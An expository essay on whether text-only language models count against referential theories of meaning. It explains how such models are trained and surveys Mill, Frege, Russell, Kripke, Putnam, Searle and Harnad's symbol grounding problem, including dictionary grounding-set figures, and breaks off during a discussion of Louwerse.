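# Do Language Models That Learn From Text Alone Refute the Referential Theory of Meaning?

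## Form, meaning and reference in a system trained on text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A text-only model has learned to do this from written language, without images, sound or a body. The referential theory of meaning is a family of views in the philosophy of language that treat what an expression stands for, and so what makes sentences true, as central to its meaning. Philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the fluency of text-only models counts against these views.

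Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the puzzle with the sentence "Apples are fruits". A text-only model can write this true sentence, yet it has never seen, touched or tasted an apple and could not sort apples from oranges. An English speaker who writes the same sentence is talking about apples. If the model's word "apples" also refers to apples, something must connect the two, and it is not obvious what. If the word refers to nothing, then a system can use it much as speakers do without any connection to the fruit, which raises the question of what that connection contributes when humans use the word.

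### How a text-only model works

Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while a rarer word may be split, as "highest" is into "high" and "est". Each token is at first only an entry in a numbered list, and its position in the list is unrelated to anything it might refer to.

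The model then swaps each entry for a vector, a long row of numbers. Vectors are useful because of an idea that the linguist J. R. Firth summarized in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Older systems applied this idea by counting how often words occur near each other. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, the row for "cherry" might have 442 in the column for "pie" and 2 in the column for "computer". The row for "strawberry" would look much the same, so the two vectors would point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the words are. Current models learn their vectors by predicting text instead of counting, but the information still comes from which words occur near each other.

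This input vector is fixed. Once training is over, the token "bank" enters the model with the same vector in "She withdrew her money and left the bank" as in "The swimmer sat on the river bank". The layers of the network then compute new vectors that depend on the surrounding text. In each layer an operation called attention compares the vector at one position with those at others, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum:

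a_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here v_j is a vector computed from the token at position j, and α_ij is the weight that position j receives in the new vector for position i. In a model that generates text, j covers only position i and the positions before it. A small network then transforms each new vector, and the next layer repeats the process. By the upper layers, the vector at "bank" differs between the two sentences.

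Whether a vector is fixed or contextual matters for any claim about what it represents. English uses "bank" for two unrelated things, so the word's fixed vector is a poor candidate for a representation of either. The vectors that the model computes in context are better candidates.

From the vector at the last position the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Apples grow on", a well-trained model gives "trees" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. Pre-training produces this ability. The model starts with random parameters, makes a prediction at each point in a huge body of text, and has its parameters adjusted so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. Formally, training maximises

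L = Σ_i log P(u_i | u_{i−k}, …, u_{i−1}; Θ)

where u_i is the actual token, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. The text may run to trillions of tokens, and nobody has to label it, since each next token is its own answer key. No step compares a sentence with the state of affairs it describes. A false sentence about apples goes into training in the same way as a true one.

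Post-training makes a pre-trained model useful to people. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. Often, people then judge its answers, a second model is trained to predict their judgements, and the first model is adjusted towards answers that score well. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the score. Human feedback adds a different kind of signal, because a person who knows about apples can mark down a falsehood about them, but the model itself still receives only text and scores. Some philosophers nonetheless think that human feedback enables chatbots to refer, whereas models that have only been pre-trained cannot. Søgaard (2025) counts this view among the standard positions in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*.

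Many current systems also process images and are still often called "large language models." The puzzle about apples concerns models that do not process images.

### Form, reference, truth conditions and sense

The form of "Apples are fruits" is its string of letters or tokens, apart from what the string means. The French sentence "Les pommes sont des fruits" has the same meaning in a different form. A single form can also have more than one meaning, as "bank" does. The input and output of a text-only model are both forms.

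Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing, kind or property it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) sets out one standard way to make this precise, which treats an expression's reference as its contribution to the truth or falsity of sentences. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false. The obvious explanation is that the two names stand for different men, only one of whom held that office. A phrase like "is a Democrat" must then combine with a person to give a truth value, so its reference is a function that returns "true" for members of the Democratic Party and "false" for everything else.

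The truth conditions of a sentence are the ways the world would have to be for the sentence to be true, while its truth value is whether it is actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example "Anand is a chess player", which is true but would have been false if Anand had spent his time very differently. A person can know what would make the sentence true without knowing whether it is.

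Meaning also seems to go beyond reference. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both stand for the planet Venus, yet it took astronomy to establish that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, unlike the trivial truth that the Morning Star is the Morning Star. Gottlob Frege, the German logician who made this example famous, held that the two phrases differ in sense, the way an expression presents what it stands for. W. V. Quine gave a similar example using "cordate", an animal with a heart, and "renate", an animal with kidneys. If every cordate is a renate and vice versa, the two words apply to exactly the same animals. But John may believe that all cordates are cordates and have no opinion about whether they have kidneys. Replacing the second "cordates" with "renates" in "John believes that all cordates are cordates" can therefore make a true sentence false, even though the reference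 stays the same.

Referential theorists have known about this result for more than a century, and most of them accommodate it by adding something to reference. Evidence that meaning has a component besides reference, even one that models learn very well, is therefore compatible with most referential theories. Evidence from the models would refute these theories only if it showed that reference is not essential to meaning.

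### What meanings are, what fixes them, and what a speaker needs

In 1970, the philosopher David Lewis distinguished the question of what the expressions of a language mean from the question of which psychological and social facts make a group of people speakers of that language and not another. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. Philosophers now call an answer to the first question a semantic theory and an answer to the second a metasemantic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to two jobs for an anthropologist who studies table manners. One is describing which acts count as rude in a community, and the other is asking what it is about any community that puts one set of manners in force there.

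The debate about language models mixes the question of what fixes a word's meaning with the question of what an individual needs in order to use the word competently. These questions can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) recounts a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which does not distinguish him from any other physicist they have heard of. Even someone who has just overheard the name and knows nothing about its bearer can ask "Who is Feynman?", and the question is about Feynman. If Kripke is right, what connects the name to Feynman need not be anything the speaker knows about him.

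The word "apple" may stand for a kind of fruit, and it may do so because generations of English speakers have used it for that fruit. Both can be true even if a given user gets by with knowing that apples grow on trees, that people eat them, and that cider comes from them, all of which a person could read in a book.

A fluent model directly shows how much a user of words can do without perceiving anything. A conclusion about what meanings are, or what fixes them, needs a further premise linking the user's capacities to the meaning of the word. Elan Barenholtz argued in 2026 from the models' competence that words do not get their meaning by referring to the world. That argument needs such a premise, and so does the opposing argument that a model's words are empty because the model lacks experience.

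### Words that refer and speakers who refer

Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a contrast from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the shape of an English sentence about the mathematician Peano, and that a friend called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' trail is not about anyone, although a passer-by can read it as if it were. Luke's message is about Peano, even if its claim about him is false. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words in a model's output are more like the trail or the message. They leave aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to Peano.

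In 1977 Kripke distinguished what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to in using it. In his example, two neighbours see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones, and one of them says that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but in a sense the speaker has referred to Smith. If the two kinds of reference can differ in this way, a model's word "apples" might refer to apples even though the model, lacking any intention to talk about them, refers to nothing.

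Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, argues that Kripke's uses of speaker's reference do not justify the claim that there are two kinds of reference. A programme named after the philosopher Paul Grice explains what words refer to by what speakers use them to refer to. On this view, a model's words can refer only if they depend on someone's intentions, most likely those of the people who wrote the training text.

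### Kinds of linguistic competence

"Competence" is also ambiguous. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in real situations. Formal competence includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that the verb in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" agrees with "keys". Functional competence draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

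Their evidence for the distinction comes from the human brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond during arithmetic and logic problems. Some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess and work out causes and effects.

Text-only learning is enough for a great deal of formal competence. Mahowald and colleagues report a model that learned from about as much language as a child might encounter and then scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, where people score 89%. They also describe models that handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics. They judged functional competence patchy overall, based on the models of 2023 and early 2024. Van Duijn and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2026,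 still find that models' understanding in use is real but uneven, and tied to the statistics of the training text. Mahowald and colleagues also observe that functional skills often owe much to training beyond next-token prediction, so a finished chatbot's success at a task does not necessarily show what predicting text teaches.

Mahowald and colleagues divide meaning between formal competence, which includes the meanings of words and how they combine, and functional competence, which includes general conceptual knowledge. Anyone who argues from the models' "linguistic competence" has to specify which kind they mean, because mastery of grammar would not surprise a referential theorist. The harder case for the theory is a model that also gets facts about apples right, such as that they float, that they bruise, and that a person who has eaten the last one cannot offer it to a guest.

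### The question and its possible answers

In May and June 2022, before chatbots became household products, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked specialists in language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Among the 327 respondents who had recently published in the field, 51% of those who took a side said yes. The figure rose to 67% for models also trained on images or other kinds of data, so a fair number of respondents thought that data beyond text makes a difference. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and some of the disagreement may have been about the word. The respondents were only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

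The narrower question here is whether the competence of text-only models gives a reason to reject the view that reference is central to meaning. One can answer yes by arguing that meaning lies in relations among words or concepts, which text supplies. The possible arguments for answering no are that the models have mastered form but mean nothing by it, that their words refer thanks to the people who wrote the training text, that their internal states refer in their own right, or that what a single user of a language can do leaves open what fixes the meanings of its words. Some of these answers can be combined. Søgaard holds that models grasp relations among expressions and also achieve reference, through both their internal structure and their links to human speakers.

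## What referential theories of meaning claim

Referential theories differ in what they require of a speaker. Some require a person to have perceived something before they can talk about the world at all, while others require only that the person belong to a community that has a word for the thing. The fluency of a text-only model could therefore refute one referential theory without refuting another. The theories also differ on what a meaning is and what attaches it to a word.

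### Words as names

In the simplest referential theory, every word names a thing, and that thing is the word's meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein opened *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a passage in which Augustine recalls learning to speak by watching adults name objects and move towards them. On this view, pointing connects words to things, so a learner has to perceive what a word stands for. Wittgenstein replied with the example of a shopkeeper who is given a list that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a chart of colour samples, and counts aloud to five, taking out an apple at each number. The word "five" is useful here even though it doesn't name anything in the shop. Few philosophers have held the theory in this form, and refuting it does not refute the more careful versions.

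The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Of Names*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), that words name things rather than our ideas of things. Someone who says that the sun is the cause of day is stating a belief about the sun, not claiming that thinking of the sun makes people think of day. Mill concluded that "sun" is the name of the sun itself, though he granted that the word calls up only an idea in a hearer's mind.

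Mill then distinguished what a word denotes from what it connotes, in a passage reproduced in The Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation*. "White" denotes snow, paper and sea foam, and it connotes whiteness, the attribute that makes the word apply to them. A proper name denotes its bearer but connotes nothing. Dartmouth may owe its name to its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but if an earthquake moved the river, the town could still be called Dartmouth. Philosophers now use "Millian" for the purest referential theory, the view that a name's meaning is simply its bearer. But Mill himself held that proper names strictly have no meaning, and that the meaning of other names "resides not in what they denote but in what they connote".

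### Sense, description and acquaintance

Frege added sense to reference to account for cases like the Morning Star and the Evening Star. On his account, the sense of an expression is what a speaker grasps in understanding it, and it determines what the expression refers to. A speaker can grasp the sense without perceiving the referent. Frege was mainly interested in arithmetic, and nobody perceives the number two. For an ordinary name such as "Aristotle", he suggested that the sense might be something like "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", and that it might vary from speaker to speaker.

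In *On Denoting* (1905), Russell tried to do without the notion of sense. He argued that a phrase like "the author of *Waverley*" has no meaning by itself, although every sentence that contains it does. He analyzed "The author of *Waverley* was a man" as "One and only one entity wrote *Waverley*, and that one was a man", which no longer contains the phrase. He thought most ordinary names are abbreviated descriptions and can be analyzed away in the same way.

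What remains after the unpacking must still connect with the world, and Russell set the strictest condition in the referential tradition for this connection. In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911), he defined acquaintance as direct awareness of an object, and held that a person can understand a proposition only if acquainted with all its constituents. His reason was that nobody can judge or suppose anything without knowing what the judgement or supposition is about. He thought the principle was evident to anyone who understood it, and offered little other support for it.

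The condition allows speakers to talk about things they have never perceived, but for Russell everything they understand must rest on direct awareness of something. Russell (1912), in a book chapter also called *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, excluded physical objects from the things people are acquainted with. A person looking at a table is acquainted with a patch of brown and a feeling of hardness, and knows the table only as whatever causes them. People are also acquainted with memories, their own thoughts and feelings, and universals such as whiteness and brotherhood. Those who never met Bismarck can think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire, provided that the description leads back to something they are acquainted with, usually testimony they have heard or read.

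### How truth conditions come from parts

In the 1960s and 1970s, some philosophers made the truth conditions of sentences central to the theory of meaning. Donald Davidson proposed in 1967 that a theory of meaning for a language could be a finite set of axioms from which one can derive, for every sentence, a statement of when it is true. Richard Montague applied to English the methods that logicians had developed for artificial languages. In a 1970 paper, David Lewis criticised linguists who explained sentences by translating them into a special notation, because a person could master the translation and still not know what would make the sentence true. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," he wrote. His complaint that translating symbols into more symbols never explains what they mean is a forerunner of the worry about text-only models.

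For these philosophers the meaning of a word is its contribution to truth conditions. "Peano was Italian" is a simple case. Leaving tense aside, a semantic theory needs three statements to deal with it:

1. "Peano" refers to p, the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.
2. "was Italian" refers to a function I, which returns "true" for anyone who was Italian and "false" for everything else.
3. A sentence that consists of a name and a predicate has the value that the predicate's function returns for the name's referent.

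By the third statement the value of the sentence is I(p). By the first two, I(p) is "true" if and only if Giuseppe Peano was Italian, and that is the truth condition. To cover ways the world might have been, Montague and Lewis let the function vary with a possible situation w. The sentence's meaning can then be the set of situations in which it would be true:

{w : I_w(p) = true}

A situation in which Peano's family emigrated before his birth and he grew up Argentine is outside the set.

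The derivation explains why the truth of the sentence depends on both language and the world. If we replace "Peano" with "Dedekind", the name of a German mathematician, the function returns "false". The derivation also explains valid inference. If Peano was Italian and Peano was a logician, then I and a corresponding function L for "was a logician" both return "true" for p. "Some logician was Italian" is true if both functions return "true" for at least one thing, so it follows from the two premises. The same reasoning works for any name and any two predicates. It fails if "Peano" names one man in the first premise and another in the second, and the obvious explanation is that the name's reference has changed.

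Speakers also understand sentences they have never heard or read. Someone who knows what 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates refer to can use the third statement to work out the truth conditions of a million sentences, most of which nobody has ever uttered. Adding "not" and "and" makes the number of sentences unlimited. A theory that replaces reference with relations among words or concepts has to explain these facts another way.

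All of this assumes the first statement. What makes "Peano" refer to Peano is a question for metasemantics. Truth-conditional semantics itself doesn't answer it, and so leaves open whether the speaker must have perceived him.

### Gödel and Schmidt

One answer, which goes back to Frege and Russell, is that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it or, in later versions, whoever fits most of a cluster of descriptions. Kripke attacked this answer with an invented story in his January 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man called Schmidt really did the work, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt would then fit the description, so if descriptions fixed reference, people who say "Gödel" would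 have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thought it plain that they would instead have been saying something false about Gödel.

Kripke paired his invented Gödel case with a real one. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, but Kripke had heard that Dedekind discovered them first. Nobody concludes that "Peano" refers to Dedekind. The Feynman case had already suggested that a speaker can refer to someone without any identifying knowledge, since people can use Feynman's name while knowing only that he was a physicist. In the Gödel and Peano cases, the speaker does have identifying information, but it picks out the wrong man and the name still refers to the right one.

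Defenders of descriptions can choose a safer one, such as "the man to whom people attribute the proof". Kripke replied that this is circular, because people must already be referring to Gödel to attribute a proof to him. If everyone in the community used "Gödel" for whoever the community credits, nobody would have credited anyone in particular. Holton (2005), in lecture notes on Kripke, lists another repair, designed for the objection that Aristotle might never have taught Alexander, so "Aristotle" cannot simply mean "the teacher of Alexander". The repair is to read the description as first picking out a man, and the rest of the sentence as saying what might have happened to him. That may answer the objection about Aristotle, but it doesn't help with Schmidt, because in that story the description picks out the wrong man to begin with.

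The argument depends on a judgement about an imaginary case, and some people may not share it. Stanley (2008) discusses this problem in *What Kripke Should have Said*, citing work by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. If so, some communities may use some names descriptively. Kripke had allowed that a person can decide to use a name for whoever proved the theorem, and Stanley points out that the Gödel case is only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments. The result would not support the view that reference requires perception, since a person can associate a description with Gödel without having seen him.

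Kripke's alternative is known as the causal-historical account. Someone first names a thing, usually by pointing to it, in what Kripke called a baptism. Others pick up the name and pass it on. Each new user must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, so a man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new use of it. The name's actual history determines what it refers to, even if the speaker has forgotten that history or misremembers it. Someone who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if he wrongly remembers learning the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

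Kripke did not claim to have a complete theory. A chain connects "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, yet children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint, and Kripke did not say exactly what separates chains that carry reference from those that do not. But on his account, later users of a name clearly do not need to have perceived the thing it names. Even the first user may not need to. Kripke supposes that the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. Leverrier's description did depend on observations, but they were observations of those other planets.

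### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Putnam made a related argument about common nouns in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He tried to show that two traditional assumptions cannot both be true. One is that knowing the meaning of a word is just being in a certain psychological state that does not presuppose anything outside the person. The other is that the meaning of a word determines what it applies to. Together they entail that two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

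Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a compound he abbreviated as XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H2O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. In Putnam's example, an Earthling called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every thought and feeling. Putnam held that when Oscar said "water" the word applied to H2O, while his double's word applied to XYZ.

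Putnam argued that a person who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Science may take a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid. Someone on Earth in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This is Putnam's reply to anyone who objects that the word applied to both liquids in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed it.

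In one sense, Oscar does not know what his word "water" applies to, because he could not tell water from a perfect imitation. But he has been drinking water all his life. Twin Earth therefore supports the conclusion that the character of a speaker's experience does not fix reference on its own, but it leaves open whether a speaker can refer to something without having had contact with it.

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said his concept of the one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people buy, sell and wear gold, and they all need the word, but only some of them can test whether a ring is really gold. The rest rely on those who can. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew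 to operate, whereas philosophers had thought of words as tools like a hammer, which one person can use alone. He conjectured that every linguistic community has words of this kind.

An ordinary speaker may still have to know a kind's stereotype, which is Putnam's term for the standard description of a typical member. The stereotype of a tiger is usually enough to recognise one. For an elm it may be no more than "common deciduous tree", and for molybdenum just "metal". A person could learn all of these from a book.

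Mandelkern and Linzen note that some people who use "elm" and "beech" correctly have never come across either tree. Luke, who wrote the text message about Peano, may have read only a one-sentence article that wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano would then be false and come entirely from text, but his message would still be about Peano.

A word's history may not be enough to settle what it refers to. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), points out that whenever people have used "water" in the presence of H2O, they have also been in the presence of oxygen. History may therefore explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Deferring to chemists does not settle the matter either, because what they count as water varies with the experiment. Putnam's account can appeal to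 the speaker, who points to a liquid and intends the word for that liquid, but then reference depends partly on what speakers have in mind. Ostertag's objection is to versions of externalism that leave out thoughts and intentions altogether, and for those it looks hard to answer.

Kripke and Putnam moved the field far toward externalism, though the philosopher Sarah Sawyer overstated the agreement when she told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now." A critic who argues only against acquaintance, or only against Augustine's picture of language, is attacking a position that most defenders of the referential theory gave up decades ago.

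### Words that fit badly

Some names have no bearer. Leverrier proposed that another planet, closer to the Sun, caused an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called it "Vulcan", but no such planet exists. If the meaning of a name is its bearer, "Vulcan is a planet" should be meaningless, and "Vulcan does not exist" could not be true.

Russell's solution was to interpret "The present King of France is bald" as meaning that exactly one person is now King of France and that this person is bald, which is false. "The present King of France is not bald" is false if it means that there is such a king and he is not bald, and true if it means that there is no bald King of France. Russell took an empty name such as "Apollo" to be short for a description, perhaps "the sun-god", and analyzed it the same way. He preferred this to Alexius Meinong's theory, which allows for objects that do not exist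 and so risks contradictions, and to Frege's device of assigning an arbitrary referent to phrases that lack one.

Anyone persuaded by the Gödel and Schmidt example cannot use Russell's solution, because it treats names as descriptions. Keith Donnellan suggested in 1974 that a statement like "Vulcan does not exist" is true when the history of the name leads back to a mistake or a fiction instead of a thing. Some Millians add that "Vulcan is a planet" expresses an incomplete proposition, which cannot be true. These replies get the truth of such statements right, but they are less satisfying about what the astronomers were thinking when they searched for Vulcan. That is the best evidence for critics of referential theories. Still, the astronomers were trying to refer to a planet, in a language where names usually refer to things, and discovering that they had failed meant discovering that there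 was no such planet.

Names that refer to the same thing cause the opposite problem. Mill held that "Tully is Cicero" conveys only that both names are marks for the same man. That seems too little, since a student can learn some Roman history from the sentence. Considering possible situations helps distinguish the meanings of Quine's "cordate" and "renate", since there could have been animals with hearts and no kidneys, but it does not help with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the old names for the Evening Star and the Morning Star. Kripke argued that both names stand for Venus in every possible situation.

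Followers of Frege say that the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense. Millians such as Nathan Salmon reply that the names have the same meaning, and that people may fail to realise this because they recognise the planet in two different ways. Their view implies that anyone who believes that Hesperus is Hesperus also believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, whether or not they would say so. Both camps agree that something besides reference explains what people infer and what surprises them, but they disagree about whether to count it as part of meaning.

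Logical words were already a problem for Augustine's picture, since there is nothing to point to for "not" or "every". Russell gave such words no meaning in isolation and instead explained whole sentences containing them. On his account, "Nothing is perfect" means that "x is perfect" is false whatever x may be. Semanticists in Montague's tradition assign these words functions. "Not" turns "true" into "false" and "false" into "true", while "every" takes two predicates and returns "true" when everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The derivations still work, but "reference" has become a rather technical term. No one named the function for "and" by pointing at it. More plausibly, the word refers to that function because of how people reason with it, such as by inferring "Peano was Italian" from "Peano was Italian and Dedekind was German". A referential theorist can concede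 that inference fixes the reference of logical words without saying the same about "apple".

Referential theorists usually hold that abstract nouns stand for attributes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Stuart Mill*, Mill took "old" to name things and "old age" to name one of their attributes. Some nouns don't fit this account. People do things for someone's sake, for example, but nobody supposes that there are sakes. Quine advised treating "for the sake of" as a single unit and not looking for a referent inside it. Causal-historical theorists have a further problem. On most views, numbers and attributes do not cause anything, so it is hard to see how a causal chain could begin with one. These theorists can say that the name was introduced by a description, as when someone introduces "pi" for the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, but they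 must then explain how the words in the description refer.

### Whether the speaker has to have perceived anything

A system without senses that understood "Apples are fruits" would be a problem for Russell. He held that understanding a sentence requires acquaintance with its constituents, and that people become aware of a universal such as yellow by seeing enough yellow things. He also observed that we can think of Julius Caesar as "the man whose name was *Julius Caesar*", where the name is a noise or shape with which we are acquainted. Perhaps a text-only model has something comparable with its tokens, and with relations between them such as "before". That would not be enough for it to understand "man", let alone "apple", so a defender of Russell would have to deny that the model understands, however well it writes. The models' fluency is evidence against the acquaintance principle only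 if such fluent use amounts to understanding, but anyone who accepts that premise has a strong case against the principle.

Text-only models pose much less of a challenge to the causal-historical account. A model's ability to use "elm" sensibly without having seen an elm is consistent with Putnam's account, which requires only a thin stereotype and a community that includes some experts. Luke got his connection to Peano from a single sentence. Whether a model can inherit reference as Luke does is a separate question, and models may not meet Kripke's requirement of an intention at each link. If they can't inherit reference, their words do not refer, but it would not follow that people's words get their meaning without reference.

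It would be a problem for Kripke and Putnam if a language worked just as ours does even though nobody in its history had ever been in contact with anything outside it. Text-only models are not an example, because their training text comes from people who had seen elms, drunk water and met Peano.

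## What grounded theories of meaning claim

Kripke and Putnam allow a speaker to rely on other people's contact with the world. But grounded theorists, most of them psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers, hold that a person or machine understands a language only if it can connect at least some of the words to its own perception and action. Someone who understands "apple" must either be able to pick out apples or understand the word through other words they can connect to experience. This requirement resembles Russell's acquaintance principle, except that it concerns the ability to recognise and handle ordinary things.

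### The Chinese Room

In the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in strings of Chinese characters. The person matches the shapes against the rules and passes back other strings, which Chinese readers take for sensible answers. The person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

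One reply is that the whole system of person, rules and characters understands Chinese, and the person is only a part of it. Searle denied this too. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), he held that even adding cameras and microphones would not help, because they would supply "just more Chinese".

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts Searle's argument for programs but not for robots. In a dialogue with GPT-4 in *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) points out that the argument works because a program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. But seeing and grasping objects are not just programs, so Searle could not become a robot by following its rules. Harnad therefore separates two tests, only the second of which tests whether a system can connect its words to the world. A system passes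 the first, T2, if its text conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. It passes the second, T3, if it can also deal with the things it talks about as a person can.

The Chinese Room argument is about understanding, and it doesn't settle whether the symbols refer to anything. When the person in the room hands out the Chinese word for "apple", a reader outside may receive a word that refers to apples, since whoever wrote the rules presumably knew Chinese.

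### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 Harnad turned Searle's argument into a question about symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) states the question as how symbols that a system manipulates only by their shapes can refer to things in the world without depending on an outside interpreter for their meaning. Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a string of characters leads only to more strings, which Harnad called a merry-go-round. The learner can keep looking up strings forever without connecting any of them to the thing it refers to, such as an apple.

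Harnad's solution was to build symbols up from the senses. An iconic representation preserves some of the shape that an object projects onto the eye or another sense organ. A categorical representation keeps only the shared features that distinguish members of a category from other things, such as those that separate apples from pears. A name attached to a categorical representation is a grounded symbol, and the system can then define new symbols by combining names it already has. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic system to combine the names.

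Harnad holds that learning a category means learning what to do with its members. The learner eats something, flees from it or names it, and finds out from the consequences whether that was right. Harnad calls the result direct grounding. Indirect grounding happens through words. An English speaker can learn "Schadenfreude" from the definition "glee at another's misfortune" if they already understand the words in it. They may have learned "glee" by seeing people who were gleeful and people who were not, and "misfortune" from other words. The theory requires only that chains of definitions end in words the learner has grounded directly, so the common objection that nobody can point to justice or democracy does not refute it.

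Other grounded theorists give perception a larger role. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes Jesse Prinz and Lawrence Barsalou's view that thinking reuses representations that arose in perception. On this view, the concept of an apple is partly made of what the brain does when a person sees or bites one, and is not a separate symbol with a sensory label.

### How many words need grounding

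If definitions can teach a learner many words, the learner might need to ground very few directly. Harnad and his collaborators tried to find out how few. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé et al., 2014), they treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define, leaving out mainly grammatical words such as "if" and "the".

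Suppose a learner already knows a set of words U. Another word is definable from U if its definition uses only words in U or words already found to be definable from U. U is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable from it. Loops of definitions can prevent this. If a dictionary defines "glee" as joy, "joy" as delight and "delight" as glee, a learner needs to know one of the three words already, and can then work out the other two. A grounding set must therefore contain at least one word from every loop, and any set that does is a grounding set.

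To find the smallest such sets, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues repeatedly removed words that were not used to define any other remaining word, until there were none left to remove. The words that remained, which they called the Kernel, made up about a tenth of each dictionary. They then searched the Kernel for a minimal grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
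|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain 1.3% to 1.5% of the words analysed. Cambridge and Longman wrote their dictionaries for learners and aimed to define everything with about 2,000 common words. Even this vocabulary was several times larger than necessary. Each dictionary has a vast number of minimal sets, and no particular word has to be in the set a learner starts from.

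These figures are approximate. The analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order and grammar, and the sets for the two largest dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible. Real definitions are also rough, so a person who knew 373 words could not in practice learn the other 25,000 from their definitions. More importantly, the calculation shows that a learner must get some words from outside the dictionary, but not that those words must come from the senses, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume. Their data fit this assumption a little awkwardly. At least half the words in the minimal sets belonged to a central core of words that define one another, and these were less concrete than core words picked at random. The remaining words in the sets were more concrete than their counterparts. A teacher therefore could not easily explain some of the words in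 the minimal sets by pointing.

Text also contains far more than definitions. In *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, Louwerse (2026) measured how well a program could use a few known words and patterns of word use to infer one aspect of meaning, whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. Word vectors place "joy" near "happiness" and "poverty" near "pollution", but these similarities alone do not show which group is pleasant. Louwerse labelled a few randomly chosen words and had the program give every other word the label of the nearest word he had labelled.

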